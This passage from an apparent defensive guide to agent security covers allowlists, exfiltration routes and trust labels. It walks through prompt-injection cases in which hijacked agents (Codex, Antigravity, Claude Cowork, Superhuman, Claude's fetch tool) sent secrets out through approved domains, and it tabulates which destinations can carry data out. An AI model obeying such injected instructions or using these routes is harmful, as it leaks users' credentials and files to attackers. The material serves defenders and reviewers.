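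Waiting a day before installing a new release isn't always enough, since Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread for about three days before anyone noticed. *Shai-Hulud 2.0*, a blog post about that attack, cites Datadog's finding that a four-day wait would have avoided essentially every version of the worm published up to then. A week leaves some margin, but it might not have caught the Amazon Q prompt, which sat in the repository for ten days before researchers reported it. Extensions that update automatically need their own setting.

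Even if everyone waits to install new releases, outside researchers and automated scanners can still discover attacks by examining those releases, as they did in several of these cases. They could still miss a quieter attack. TanStack admits it was lucky that the malware broke its tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a quick way for a named person to let a particular fix through.

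The installer also has to enforce the waiting period. The project the Nx contributor was using had a seven-day waiting period, but it ran an old version of pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, which silently ignored the setting. Operators can also get the units wrong, because pnpm counts the period in minutes and Bun, a rival installer, counts it in seconds. An operator can test the setting by using the agent's environment to try to install a harmless package released that day. The installation should fail.

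An internal mirror is a company-run store of packages. If the support agent can install only from the mirror, the company can take npm off the allowlist, and the agent can no longer fetch a package just by naming it. But many mirrors are only caches that automatically fetch whatever a user requests, so a package's presence there doesn't show that anyone chose to include it.

A package can pass all four checks and still contain text that would mislead an agent. Its README might be unchanged since release, come from the real project, be six months old and be in a mirror because an engineer needed the package. That doesn't show that anyone read it with an agent in mind. Malware scanners may also miss a harmful instruction, because it can be a polite English sentence that does nothing on a machine without an agent.

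The company should therefore limit what package text and code can do in the support agent's sandbox. It can turn off installation scripts except for packages that need them, and load instruction files only from its own repositories. The worms spread by stealing credentials, so the sandbox shouldn't contain any. A service outside the sandbox can hold the token for opening pull requests and submit them for the agent. The writer inventory should list package documentation as text from strangers, even when it arrives through the company's mirror.

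## Checking whether an approved destination can carry data out

A stranger's comment or a hostile package may get past every check on an agent's sources. The outbound claim is supposed to hold even then, so a reviewer should test it by assuming that the agent is already following an attacker's instructions and will try to send everything it can read to any destination on the list. The reviewer then has to work out whether the attacker could collect that data.

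This assumption is reasonable even for models that resist most attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. Checks on what the agent read would not have helped, because the employee had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network access and on which files the agent could read would have stopped the leak.

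An agent can leak secrets to an attacker if it has private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to send data out. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

A destination is safe only if an attacker can neither receive data there nor retrieve it later. An attacker can receive data by running a server under the approved name or by reading a log of incoming requests. They can retrieve data if the agent puts it somewhere they have access to, such as a public repository, an online form or their own account with the service. All of this can happen even if the site's owner is honest and competent. The ForcedLeak researchers had to buy a lapsed domain to collect data, but on many approved sites anyone can do so by opening an account.

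### Three approved destinations that leaked

The allowlist would stop the leak in OpenAI's example of a hostile GitHub issue, but an attacker can read OpenAI's published list and choose a destination on it. *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes a successful test of this in 2025.

Codex's preset list of 71 domains included azure.com, which belongs to Microsoft's cloud service. Any Azure customer can rent a server and give it a name ending in azure.com, and the preset allowed connections to any server with such a name. Rehberger put instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Codex to investigate it. Codex downloaded and ran a program that connected to Rehberger's server, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine and access to its code and settings.

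Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on June 10, 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. In May 2026, azure.com was still on OpenAI's published list. OpenAI warns users about leaks when they turn on internet access. An operator who then picks "Common dependencies" should assume that an attacker can rent an approved destination.

Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents, gave data an even more direct route out because its browser's default allowlist included webhook.site. Anyone can create an address there and read the requests sent to it. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published by the security company PromptArmor in November 2025, describes a user giving the agent an online guide that contained hidden instructions. The agent collected access keys and pieces of code, put them in a webhook.site address and opened it in its browser. Google may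 have included the site because developers use such services for debugging.

Google relied on a warning that users see when they first open Antigravity. Willison reports that it also listed data leaks through the browser agent as a "known issue" it was working to fix, so researchers couldn't claim a reward for reporting them. Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, reported in spring 2026 that webhook.site was still on the default allowlist, but this is weak evidence. Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes the list as an editable text file, so users can remove the entry themselves. Google also maintains a list of dangerous addresses to block, but a debugging service such as webhook.site might not qualify because it does nothing malicious itself.

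Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach few domains. One of them is api.anthropic.com, the interface through which software uses Anthropic's models. Removing it from the allowlist wasn't an option because Cowork can't function without it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak through this domain in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release.

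In a PromptArmor demonstration, a document with hidden text gave an agent running Claude Haiku an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload a confidential file there without asking anyone for approval. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same upload service.

Rehberger had already reported the fault in the feature that lets Claude run code in October 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed that report within an hour as out of scope, and confirmed five days later that it should not have done so. The network setting was called "Package managers only", but its list also included Anthropic's own API, so someone who read only the name would have missed the route through which data leaked.

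Anthropic kept the domain on Cowork's list but restricted what the agent can do there. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes only API requests that carry the token issued for that session, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

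Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything the agent can do there. A leak like Cowork's appears in the network log as a successful connection to an approved domain, so a reviewer can't rule out a leak just because the log shows no suspicious destinations.

### Questions to ask about each entry

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests several questions for vetting a destination. The table combines them with lessons from the three leaks:

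| Question | How data could leave | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers run servers or storage there? | The attacker rents some and receives the data | Azure servers, Amazon storage | Approve only the exact hostname the company uses |
| Can visitors create addresses and see the requests to them? | The attacker reads the log | webhook.site | Remove the entry |
| Does it accept uploads, posts or forms? | The agent puts the data where the attacker can read it | GitHub, npm, Google Forms | Use an internal copy, or a tool that can only read |
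| Does it accept credentials that the caller supplies? | The agent sends the data to the attacker's account | Anthropic's API | Pass only requests with the company's own credentials |
| Does it redirect visitors to other sites? | A link starts at an approved name and ends elsewhere | Sites with open redirects | Check every address in the chain |
| Does the entry contain a wildcard? | It covers names the company has never examined | All subdomains of amazonaws.com | List the required names separately |

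Keeping the company's passwords and tokens out of the sandbox is still worthwhile, but it doesn't stop data from leaving through a destination that accepts credentials from the caller, because the attacker can include their own key in the hostile text. A proxy that checks only hostnames can't distinguish that key from the company's.

A Google Form can store data that arrives with an ordinary request for a page or image. This is easy to overlook because people think of a form as something a person fills in and submits. Willison describes a January 2026 attack on Superhuman, an AI email assistant whose image allowlist included docs.google.com, the domain that hosts Google Forms. A hostile email made the assistant copy the contents of dozens of other emails into the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

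A network proxy that checks every connection will detect when a link redirects the agent to an unlisted site, but a tool that checks only the original link won't. Hackread's *Study* describes a similar weakness in Google's review of search ads. Researchers found a redirect on claude.com that let them create links starting with the genuine Claude address, and Google approved ads that used those links.

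An organisation can also block some destinations permanently, so that an employee in a hurry can't approve a request-logging service. Claude Science, for example, has an adjustable list of approved domains and a built-in list of domains it always blocks, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*.

The invented company's support agent has five approved sources, and a reviewer can apply the same questions to each:

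| Source | Could an attacker collect data there? | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Company wiki | Not while the agent can only read it | Keep write access off |
| Ticket queue | Yes, if the system emails comments to customers | Require approval for comments |
| github.com | Yes, in a public repository or the attacker's own account | Fetch issues through a tool outside the sandbox, from a fixed set of repositories |
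| docs.python.org | Probably not, since visitors can't post there or see its logs | Keep it, or use an internal copy |
| npm registry | Yes, in a package published from the attacker's account | Use the internal mirror |

The company can't make the outbound claim until it fixes the ticket queue, GitHub and npm. With the suggested changes, the sandbox would need direct access only to the wiki, the ticket queue, the Python manual and the mirror. The tool that fetches GitHub issues should accept only a repository from the fixed set and an issue number. If it accepted any web address, the agent could use it to send data out.

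The reviewer also has to check what happens to the agent's output. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the data left when an employee's application loaded an image in the agent's answer, so the relevant allowlist was the one for image sources. An agent that sends messages only to its user can also leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. The email could contain an external image, which leaked data when the user opened the message.

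### What happened to host lists in browsers

Web browsers adopted lists of approved hosts more than a decade before these agents appeared, to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into someone else's web page. Under Content Security Policy (CSP), a website sends the browser a list of hosts that may supply scripts, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else. CSP is a second line of defence, so, like the outbound claim, it has to hold after an attacker has got something past the first.

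In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses and found 26,011 different Content Security Policies (CSPs) on roughly 1.68 million hosts. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of those policies.

Many of the failures were unrelated to the approved hosts. Most policies, for example, also allowed scripts written directly into the page, which largely defeats their purpose. But 75.81% of all policies approved at least one host that an attacker could use to run a script, as did 41.65% of the 2,437 policies that avoided the most obvious mistakes. Both figures are minimums because the researchers' automated checks covered only a few known weaknesses.

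Some of the unsafe hosts offered data services that built a script partly from text in the request, so an attacker could influence what the script did. Others stored a copy of AngularJS, a popular programming library that can run commands contained in a page. The hosts weren't malicious, and these features caused no trouble on their own sites, so their owners had little reason to remove them. Google Forms presents a similar problem for agents because it is designed to store whatever people submit.

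Very short lists were fairly safe, but attackers could bypass 94.8% of policies that approved 12 hosts, the median number. Of the 15 most commonly approved hosts, 14 had unsafe features, though two of these were unsafe only in combination with another setting. Attackers needed only ten hosts to bypass 68% of all policies. If those ten had removed their unsafe features, the other approved hosts would still have left 66% open to attack.

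Website owners could narrow an allowlist entry to a particular path, but browsers stopped enforcing the path after a redirect. Google also found path lists hard to maintain. In 2015, one Google Maps application needed five major changes to its policy. Its path list grew to 15 long paths and still included at least one unsafe address.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended approving individual scripts instead of hosts. The website attaches an unpredictable single-use code, called a nonce, to each approved script, and the browser refuses scripts without the code. A new setting, "strict-dynamic", lets an approved script load others and makes the browser ignore the list of hosts. Google switched Maps to this approach and hadn't needed to change the application's policy again by the time the paper appeared. Google also adopted it for Photos, Cloud Console and other products. In a 2017 talk at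 HITB, *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, the researchers recommended using "strict-dynamic" with either nonces or hashes.

Host lists remained in use, but Roth, Barron and colleagues found other problems with them when they studied the history of CSP on 10,000 popular sites. Attackers could bypass even apparently secure lists through expired or mistyped domains. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* describes a newer attempt to control where a page can connect. The website lists permitted URL patterns, and the browser checks every connection, including redirects, against them.

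The 2016 percentages don't apply directly to agents, because those lists controlled incoming scripts rather than outgoing data. The mistake is similar, though, because approving a host for one purpose also allows everything else it can do. For agents, the closest equivalent to approving a single script is approving a single address or type of request.

### Rules that look beyond the hostname

Limiting Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests would block an upload like the one in the Cowork attack, which normally needs a POST request. The limit wouldn't have stopped the Antigravity or Superhuman leaks, because a GET request carried the data in the web address. An attacker with a server under azure.com could read data that arrived the same way. To apply the rule, the proxy has to decrypt secure traffic, and Anthropic's local proxy doesn't do that by default.

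OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the whole address, which applies when ChatGPT fetches web content:

1. A separate program explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent wants to open an address automatically, OpenAI looks for exactly the same address in that record.
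3. If the address is there, the agent can open it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue.

If a hostile page tells the agent to add the user's email address to the end of a link, the resulting URL is unlikely to exist anywhere on the public web, so the check should fail. The rule doesn't depend on the site's reputation, so ChatGPT can still open public pages on obscure sites. When a URL isn't in the record, protection depends on how the user responds to a warning. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Those were a different kind of prompt, but the finding suggests that many people would click through a warning they saw often.

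An agent can still leak small amounts of data by choosing which public pages to open. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that 36 recorded pages on a website are enough to represent every letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper.

If an attacker controls *N* such pages, each visit can convey log₂ *N* bits. An agent could reveal a six-digit login code in six visits with 36 pages, or in two with 1,000. A 30-megabyte file, about the most that Rehberger's attack through Anthropic's API could upload at once, would take roughly 24 million visits even with 1,000 pages, so the check protects documents much better than short secrets.

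Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either would make these signals harder to send, though some information could still get out. A company also has to use the check in all its products. Rehberger had previously found that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of it.

Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude limits which addresses Claude can open based on where they came from. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Claude could open an address that the user had supplied or that had appeared in search results, but not one that Claude had composed. It could also open links in pages it had fetched, so that it could move around a website.

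*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited that exception in an attack published in July 2026. Paul's website offered Claude a series of links, and Claude spelled out private information by choosing which ones to follow. Claude hadn't composed any of the addresses, so it didn't break the rule. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

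The website showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so an employee who checked the site in a normal browser would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages. This change makes it harder for Claude to browse a manual one page at a time. Willison also pointed out in 2025 that many applications insert outside text into the message they label as the user's. Addresses in that text may count as ones the user supplied.

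OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle especially sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker with 1,000 public pages therefore can't see which of them the agent has read. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and search results may be missing or out of date.

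Connected apps can still carry data out. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't automatically disable every app in an organisation-managed workspace, and administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write data unless they can confirm that a malicious person couldn't see the result. A reviewer should apply the same test to an allowlist entry.

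Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, so it wouldn't have prevented the leak through azure.com. Users with personal accounts can also turn it off for a single chat. A risk assessment that relies on Lockdown Mode should therefore name the product, list the enabled apps and actions, and state who can switch the mode off.

### Harm without an outbound leak

A hijacked agent can do damage even if no data reaches the attacker. OpenAI warns that even in Lockdown Mode, instructions in a saved web page or an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The invented company's support agent might read a hostile GitHub issue and advise an engineer to turn off a security check to fix an error. If the engineer did so, the company could become less secure without the agent contacting anyone outside it.

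The agent can also damage anything it has permission to change. Anthropic acknowledges that a hijacked Cowork agent could harm files in the user's chosen folder, even though the virtual machine protects the rest of the computer. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them. With the second option, the agent may still be able to change the figures in a budget. For important files, the company should keep earlier versions where the agent can't alter them.

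Some harmful changes open a route for data to leave later, like the altered DNS records in the Ghostjacking demonstration. The support agent could propose a code change that makes the company's product send customer data elsewhere. If an engineer accepted the change, the leak would come from the product, which the agent's allowlist doesn't cover. The engineer therefore needs to review the agent's code as carefully as a stranger's, even if the agent has no internet access.

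## Trusting authors and page elements instead of whole sites

Blocking outbound routes limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but the invented company's support agent still reads strangers' text on github.com. The company can't vouch for the whole site, but it may be able to justify trusting certain authors, certain parts of a page, or the few sites that a task needs.

| What the operator trusts | What the software does | What this still takes for granted |
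|---|---|---|
| The parts of a page that the site's owner vouches for | Hides the other parts from the agent | The owner is honest, and every part has the right label |
| Text from people with a certain role | Removes other people's text before the agent sees it | Those people are honest, control their own accounts and wrote what they posted |
| Data with a high enough integrity label | Blocks risky actions after the agent reads data with a lower label | The first label was right |
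| The sites that the current task needs | Blocks all other sites until the task ends | Somebody judged the need correctly, and no attacker can write on the remaining sites |

### Hiding what strangers wrote

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues propose blanking out strangers' text before the agent sees a page. The method has five steps:

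1. The site's owner labels every page element, such as a comment or an image, whose content the owner can't vouch for. This includes text that the owner imports from elsewhere, such as sellers' listings.
2. Software in the browser replaces each labelled element with a placeholder that shows only an ID, such as "merchant-name:3". The agent still sees the layout, menus and buttons. The software also masks labelled elements that appear after the page has loaded.
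3. When the agent needs something from a hidden element, it sends the ID and a question to a second model. It also has to specify the type of answer: yes or no, a number within a range, a date, or a choice from a list of up to ten options.
4. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the hidden element and answers.
5. Ordinary code checks that the answer fits the requested type and passes it to the agent without the model's reasoning.

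The design assumes that an attacker whose text reaches the quarantined model fully controls its answer. If the agent uses that model to check whether a review mentions battery life, the attacker can choose the answer, yes or no, but can't send the agent a sentence. Instructions in the attacker's text therefore never reach the model that takes actions.

The researchers built ten test sites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks required information from hidden elements, such as the number of votes on a forum post. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost per task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the baseline, but about 15% of tasks became cheaper, possibly because the agents had less clutter to read.

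The researchers also hand-labelled GitLab, a widely used code-hosting application, and tried 41 task templates from the WebArena benchmark. The agents still solved most of the tasks, but four templates required free text, such as a contributor's email address. For these, the researchers let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first, and the agents then did as well as they had without masking.

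That option depends on users reading what they approve. The support agent would need it constantly, because an engineer who asks about an error usually wants the agent to describe the workaround. Masking is much better suited to an agent that navigates, filters and counts than to one that explains what other people have written.

To test security, the researchers planted attacks with 12 goals in GitLab issues. The attacks came from a benchmark called WASP, but the originals no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers rewrote the issues and gave the agent a task that forced it to read the hostile text. The new attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 17% of cases with no defense and in 8% with a warning in its prompt. None succeeded when the agent used masking.

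The test was small, with only twelve goals, and the first two rates have margins of 8 percentage points either way. The zero rate is better evidence that the software works as designed than that no attack could ever succeed. The main reason to believe the result is the restriction on answers, which holds however persuasive the hostile text is.

### Who supplies the labels

The guarantee requires a correct label on every element. Labeling need not be much work for the site's owner, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. But most sites don't supply labels, so the researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could infer them. They first removed all visible text from each page, so the model saw only the page's structure and hostile text couldn't influence it.

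| Site | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Untrusted but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

These percentages include the harmless elements that the model hid. Of the untrusted elements alone, the model missed about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. The researchers counted types of element rather than individual elements, and a missed type might appear on every page or almost never. An operator should therefore find out which types the model missed before relying on its labels.

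In an appendix, the researchers tested the effect of a single labelling error by marking the issue description, where WASP plants its attacks, as trusted. The attack success rate rose from zero to 6% (±5 points), about the same as with the warning in the prompt, so the defence no longer guaranteed that attacks would fail. The rate may have stayed that low because the agent's instructions still warned it about malicious web content.

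*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes another way to label pages without the owner's help. Its labelling model reads text from the outermost layer of the page inwards, so it normally reaches a heading such as "Reviews" before the reviews themselves. It then labels the whole section as users' content and reads no further into it. A separate check examines each button or link, together with the layers around it, to decide whether the task needs it.

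Prismata reduced the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent failed about 70% of its tasks even without Prismata, so this result is a poor guide to how much Prismata would lower a better agent's completion rate. In a sample of 5,664 pages, Villa and Tan found that 94 of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content could have misled both the labelling model and the separate check. Language models helped identify these pieces, so the true number could be higher.

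Both methods can miss text that outside companies add to a page. Many sites run scripts from advertisers and other suppliers, and browsers treat whatever those scripts write into the main page as the site's own content. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, measured this on the front pages of 1,270 websites. Browsers' usual way of assigning content to its source missed 58.7% of third-party elements, and 86% of the pages had at least one missed element. Site owners can't reliably label such elements in advance because they don't always know what a supplier's script will write.

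Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element and shows the agent's model one element at a time, so text in one part of the page can't direct a click in another. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on a third-party element. Iqbal tested it on 1,091 real pages, using a model instructed to obey every injection. The attacks succeeded on 73.1% of pages when the model planned from the whole page. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planning stage, and those could only produce a request for the user's consent.

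INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for whole-page planning, though Iqbal estimates that running steps in parallel would cut INTACT's time to about 12 seconds. INTACT also treats anything that the site's own server delivers as the site's own text, which would include a stranger's comment stored on Reddit. The comment still couldn't direct a click elsewhere on the page, but INTACT wouldn't identify it as a stranger's.

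### An honest owner and false answers

Untrusted Content Masking, Prismata and INTACT all assume that the site's owner is honest. Untrusted Content Masking argues that any security guarantee requires trusting somebody, and that a malicious site is unsafe to visit anyway. It adds that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong reasons to protect their content.

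They suggest combining masking with an allowlist of trusted domains. Masking narrows the assumption about authorship, because the site owner no longer has to vouch for every comment. The company still has to enforce the list and check that each domain name belongs to the approved party. A stranger who takes over an approved subdomain becomes its "owner" and can leave hostile text unlabelled.

Site owners who aren't attackers can also post injections. Khodayari and colleagues found some that were meant to protect copyright. A publisher would probably not label its own injection as untrusted, so the agent would read it.

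Hidden text can also supply false information, even though it can't instruct the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite a colleague to a repository called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the repository names, so it has the quarantined model check each one in turn and accepts the first that the model marks as a match. An attacker who has planted a repository in the list could make the model mark the wrong one. The colleague would then receive access to the attacker's repository instead of the user's.

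The researchers found this fault by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who controlled every answer. They also found a way to make the agent add the wrong person to a project. Both attacks require the attacker to guess the user's task in advance. Most of the other attacks only made the agent fail. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

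The agent asks about each review separately, so a hostile review can falsify only the answer about itself. As with ordinary fake reviews, an attacker would need many of them to change an average. This protection is missing when the agent relies on a single answer. If the support agent asks whether a GitHub commenter confirmed that a fix works, a false yes could persuade an engineer to install it, so the agent should report the answer as a stranger's claim.

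### Filters by author

Code-hosting sites already record who posted each item, so an operator can filter by author without labelling any page elements. The lockdown mode in GitHub's MCP server works this way. GitHub's documentation for version 1.4.0 describes the same optional filter as at launch, with two kinds of response:

- If the agent asks for an issue or pull request by someone without push access, the server returns an error.
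- If the agent asks for the comments, reviews or sub-issues attached to an item, the server leaves out those by people without push access.

The documented list covers only these requests, not searches or requests for files, so an operator should test whether outsiders' text can still reach the agent through those.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a small test from August. A developer turned the mode on and requested two issues from someone else's public repository, one written by an outsider and one by an apparent maintainer. The server was expected to refuse only the outsider's issue, but it refused both because the developer's access token didn't have permission to look up either author's permissions. Refusing when a check fails is the safe choice, but it makes lockdown mode a poor fit for the support agent, which mostly reads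 other people's projects.

The filter can also have faults. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, describes one in servers shared by several users. The server checked authors' permissions with the credentials of whoever had connected first, even when someone else made the request. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* warns that lockdown protection could fail completely once the first user's token expired, and recommends updating to version 1.1.2. Operators who rely on the filter should record which version they are running.

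GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product involved in GitLost, used to have a lockdown setting too. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced in March that a minimum integrity level had replaced it. The operator chooses one of four levels, each of which admits everything in the level above it:

| Minimum level | What it admits |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and other changes in the project's main code |
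| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything except items from blocked users |

According to GitHub, public repositories use the "approved" level by default. Private repositories have no automatic filter, and turning one on at the "approved" level wouldn't remove anything, since every item there counts as approved. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's words pass the filter because it treats the whole repository as trusted.

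A maintainer can also approve a single item by adding a label the operator has chosen. This lets a stranger's useful bug report through after somebody has read it. An optional setting treats a thumbs-up or heart from a maintainer as approval, which is riskier because people use these reactions to agree with a comment rather than vouch for it. Authors can also edit their own issues, so an operator should test whether an issue stays approved after an edit.

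GitHub Next acknowledges in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account. Content from a dishonest maintainer would also pass the filter. GitHub Next also says the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories, which was the harm in GitLost.

### Labels that follow the data

An author filter keeps low-trust text away from the agent. Another approach lets the text in but limits what the agent can do with it. Each piece of data carries an integrity label that records its level of trust, and anything the agent produces from several pieces gets the lowest of their labels. Code outside the model checks the label before allowing an action.

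CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts details from emails, pages or files but can't take actions. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks which sources each value came from. If an account number came from a stranger's email, for example, a rule can block a payment to it or require the user's approval.

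FIDES, from Microsoft, attaches labels to the agent's working context. Once the agent reads low-integrity text, its context is labeled low-integrity too, and a rule can then block actions such as sending a message. To keep the context's label from dropping, FIDES can store the text in a variable that the agent passes along without reading. Both designs can also label data as confidential and restrict where it goes.

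These designs work best when the tools are predictable. Villa and Tan argue that CaMeL works poorly on the web because it plans all its actions in advance, but the right next step often depends on what a page contains. The same click might buy a product on one part of a page and reply to a stranger on another.

GitHub's integrity levels use the same theory. Under the two basic rules GitHub Next describes, an agent can read only items that meet its minimum integrity level, and it can write only to places that require no more integrity than it has. A small program enforces the rules by comparing labels without interpreting them. Separate code for each source, called a guard, assigns the initial label.

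If that first label is wrong, the later checks can't correct it. Suppose an operator marks everything from github.com as high-integrity because the site is on the allowlist. An issue filed by a stranger then gets a high-integrity label, and the system copies that label to everything the agent derives from the issue. Each check passes, so the log shows no violation. Iqbal makes the same point about CaMeL and FIDES, which both rely on someone having already identified the untrusted inputs.

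### One wiki page, labelled two ways

The invented company's wiki page about a build error shows how much the first label matters. Suppose the company uses four levels: 3 for product engineers, 2 for other employees, 1 for contractors and 0 for outsiders. A session starts at 3 when an engineer asks a question, and drops to the lowest level of anything the agent reads. The agent can comment on a ticket while the session is at level 3, but an engineer has to approve the comment if the session has dropped below that.

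An engineer wrote the wiki page, a salesperson corrected it, and a contractor then added the instruction to post private code on the contractor's own ticket. The company first labels pages by domain. Only staff can log in to the wiki, so every page on it gets a 3. The agent reads the page and the private code, and the session's label stays at 3. The agent then posts the code on the ticket, and the contractor receives it.

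The company then switches to labelling each page by its least-trusted writer. The page's label becomes min(3, 2, 1) = 1, and the session drops to 1 when the agent reads it. The agent can still look at the code and answer the engineer, but it needs approval to post the comment. An engineer who sees private code addressed to an unknown customer will probably refuse.

| How the company labels the page | Page label | What happens to the comment |
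|---|---|---|
| By domain | 3 | The agent posts it, and the code leaks |
| By least-trusted writer | 1 | It waits for an engineer's approval |
| By least-trusted writer, but an engineer pasted the hostile text from a customer's email | 3 | The agent posts it, and the code leaks |

In the last case, the page gets a 3 because its edit history shows only engineers, but it should get a 0 because it contains the customer's text. A writer inventory would help the company find pages where this mistake is likely. Engineers could also mark pasted text as coming from outside, though some will forget.

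Labelling by writer has a drawback too. Of the wiki's 430 editors, 30 are contractors. If each edit came from a random editor, a page with ten edits would have about a 51% chance of including at least one by a contractor (1 − (400/430)¹⁰). Over time, most pages would drop to level 1, and the agent would need approval for nearly every comment.

The company could let a product engineer review a page's source and restore the page's label, much as a maintainer approves an issue on GitHub. The restored label should apply only to the version the engineer read, and a later edit by a less trusted person should lower it again.

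### Choosing sites for each task

A permanent allowlist has to cover every task, so an agent that needs one manual today can also reach all the other sites on the list. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design in which Google's browser chooses the sites for each task. Gemini, the model that runs the agent, proposes the sites it wants to use. A separate component, which doesn't see web content, decides whether they are relevant and sorts them into two groups:

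- On read-only sites, the agent can read pages but can't click or type.
- On read-writable sites, it can do both.

The browser doesn't show the model anything from other sites, even if their content appears in a frame inside an approved page. Information the agent has read can go only to sites in the read-writable group.

These limits could have stopped the Comet attack. Summarising a Reddit post doesn't require Gmail, so the browser should have refused to let the agent open the user's email. The limits would do much less against a browser version of Invariant Labs' attack, which took place entirely on github.com.

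Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable group. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still describes limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task but doesn't mention a separate read-only group. A company that needs an agent to read a site but not act on it should test whether its version of Chrome enforces that limit.

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's content, but an agent that can see both may carry information between them. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all met the conditions for stealing data this way, provided an injection succeeded. The researchers carried out the full attack only on ChatGPT Atlas. Google may have changed Chrome since the tests.

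The limits apply to sites, not authors, so even if they work perfectly, the agent still sees readers' comments on a relevant site. It also sees text that an advertiser's script has written into the main page, because the browser treats that text as the site's own. The component that judges relevance can also make mistakes, and Parker gives no error rate for it.

If a company's tasks fall into a few clear types, it can get some of the same benefit without relying on a model's judgement. For a question about Python, the support agent could have access only to the manual. For a code fix, it could have access to the private code and the package mirror but no permission to comment on tickets. A hostile page read during one type of task then couldn't make the agent use another type's permissions, provided that each task starts a new session and that the engineer or ordinary code chooses the task's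 type.

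## Testing the list and the agent behind it

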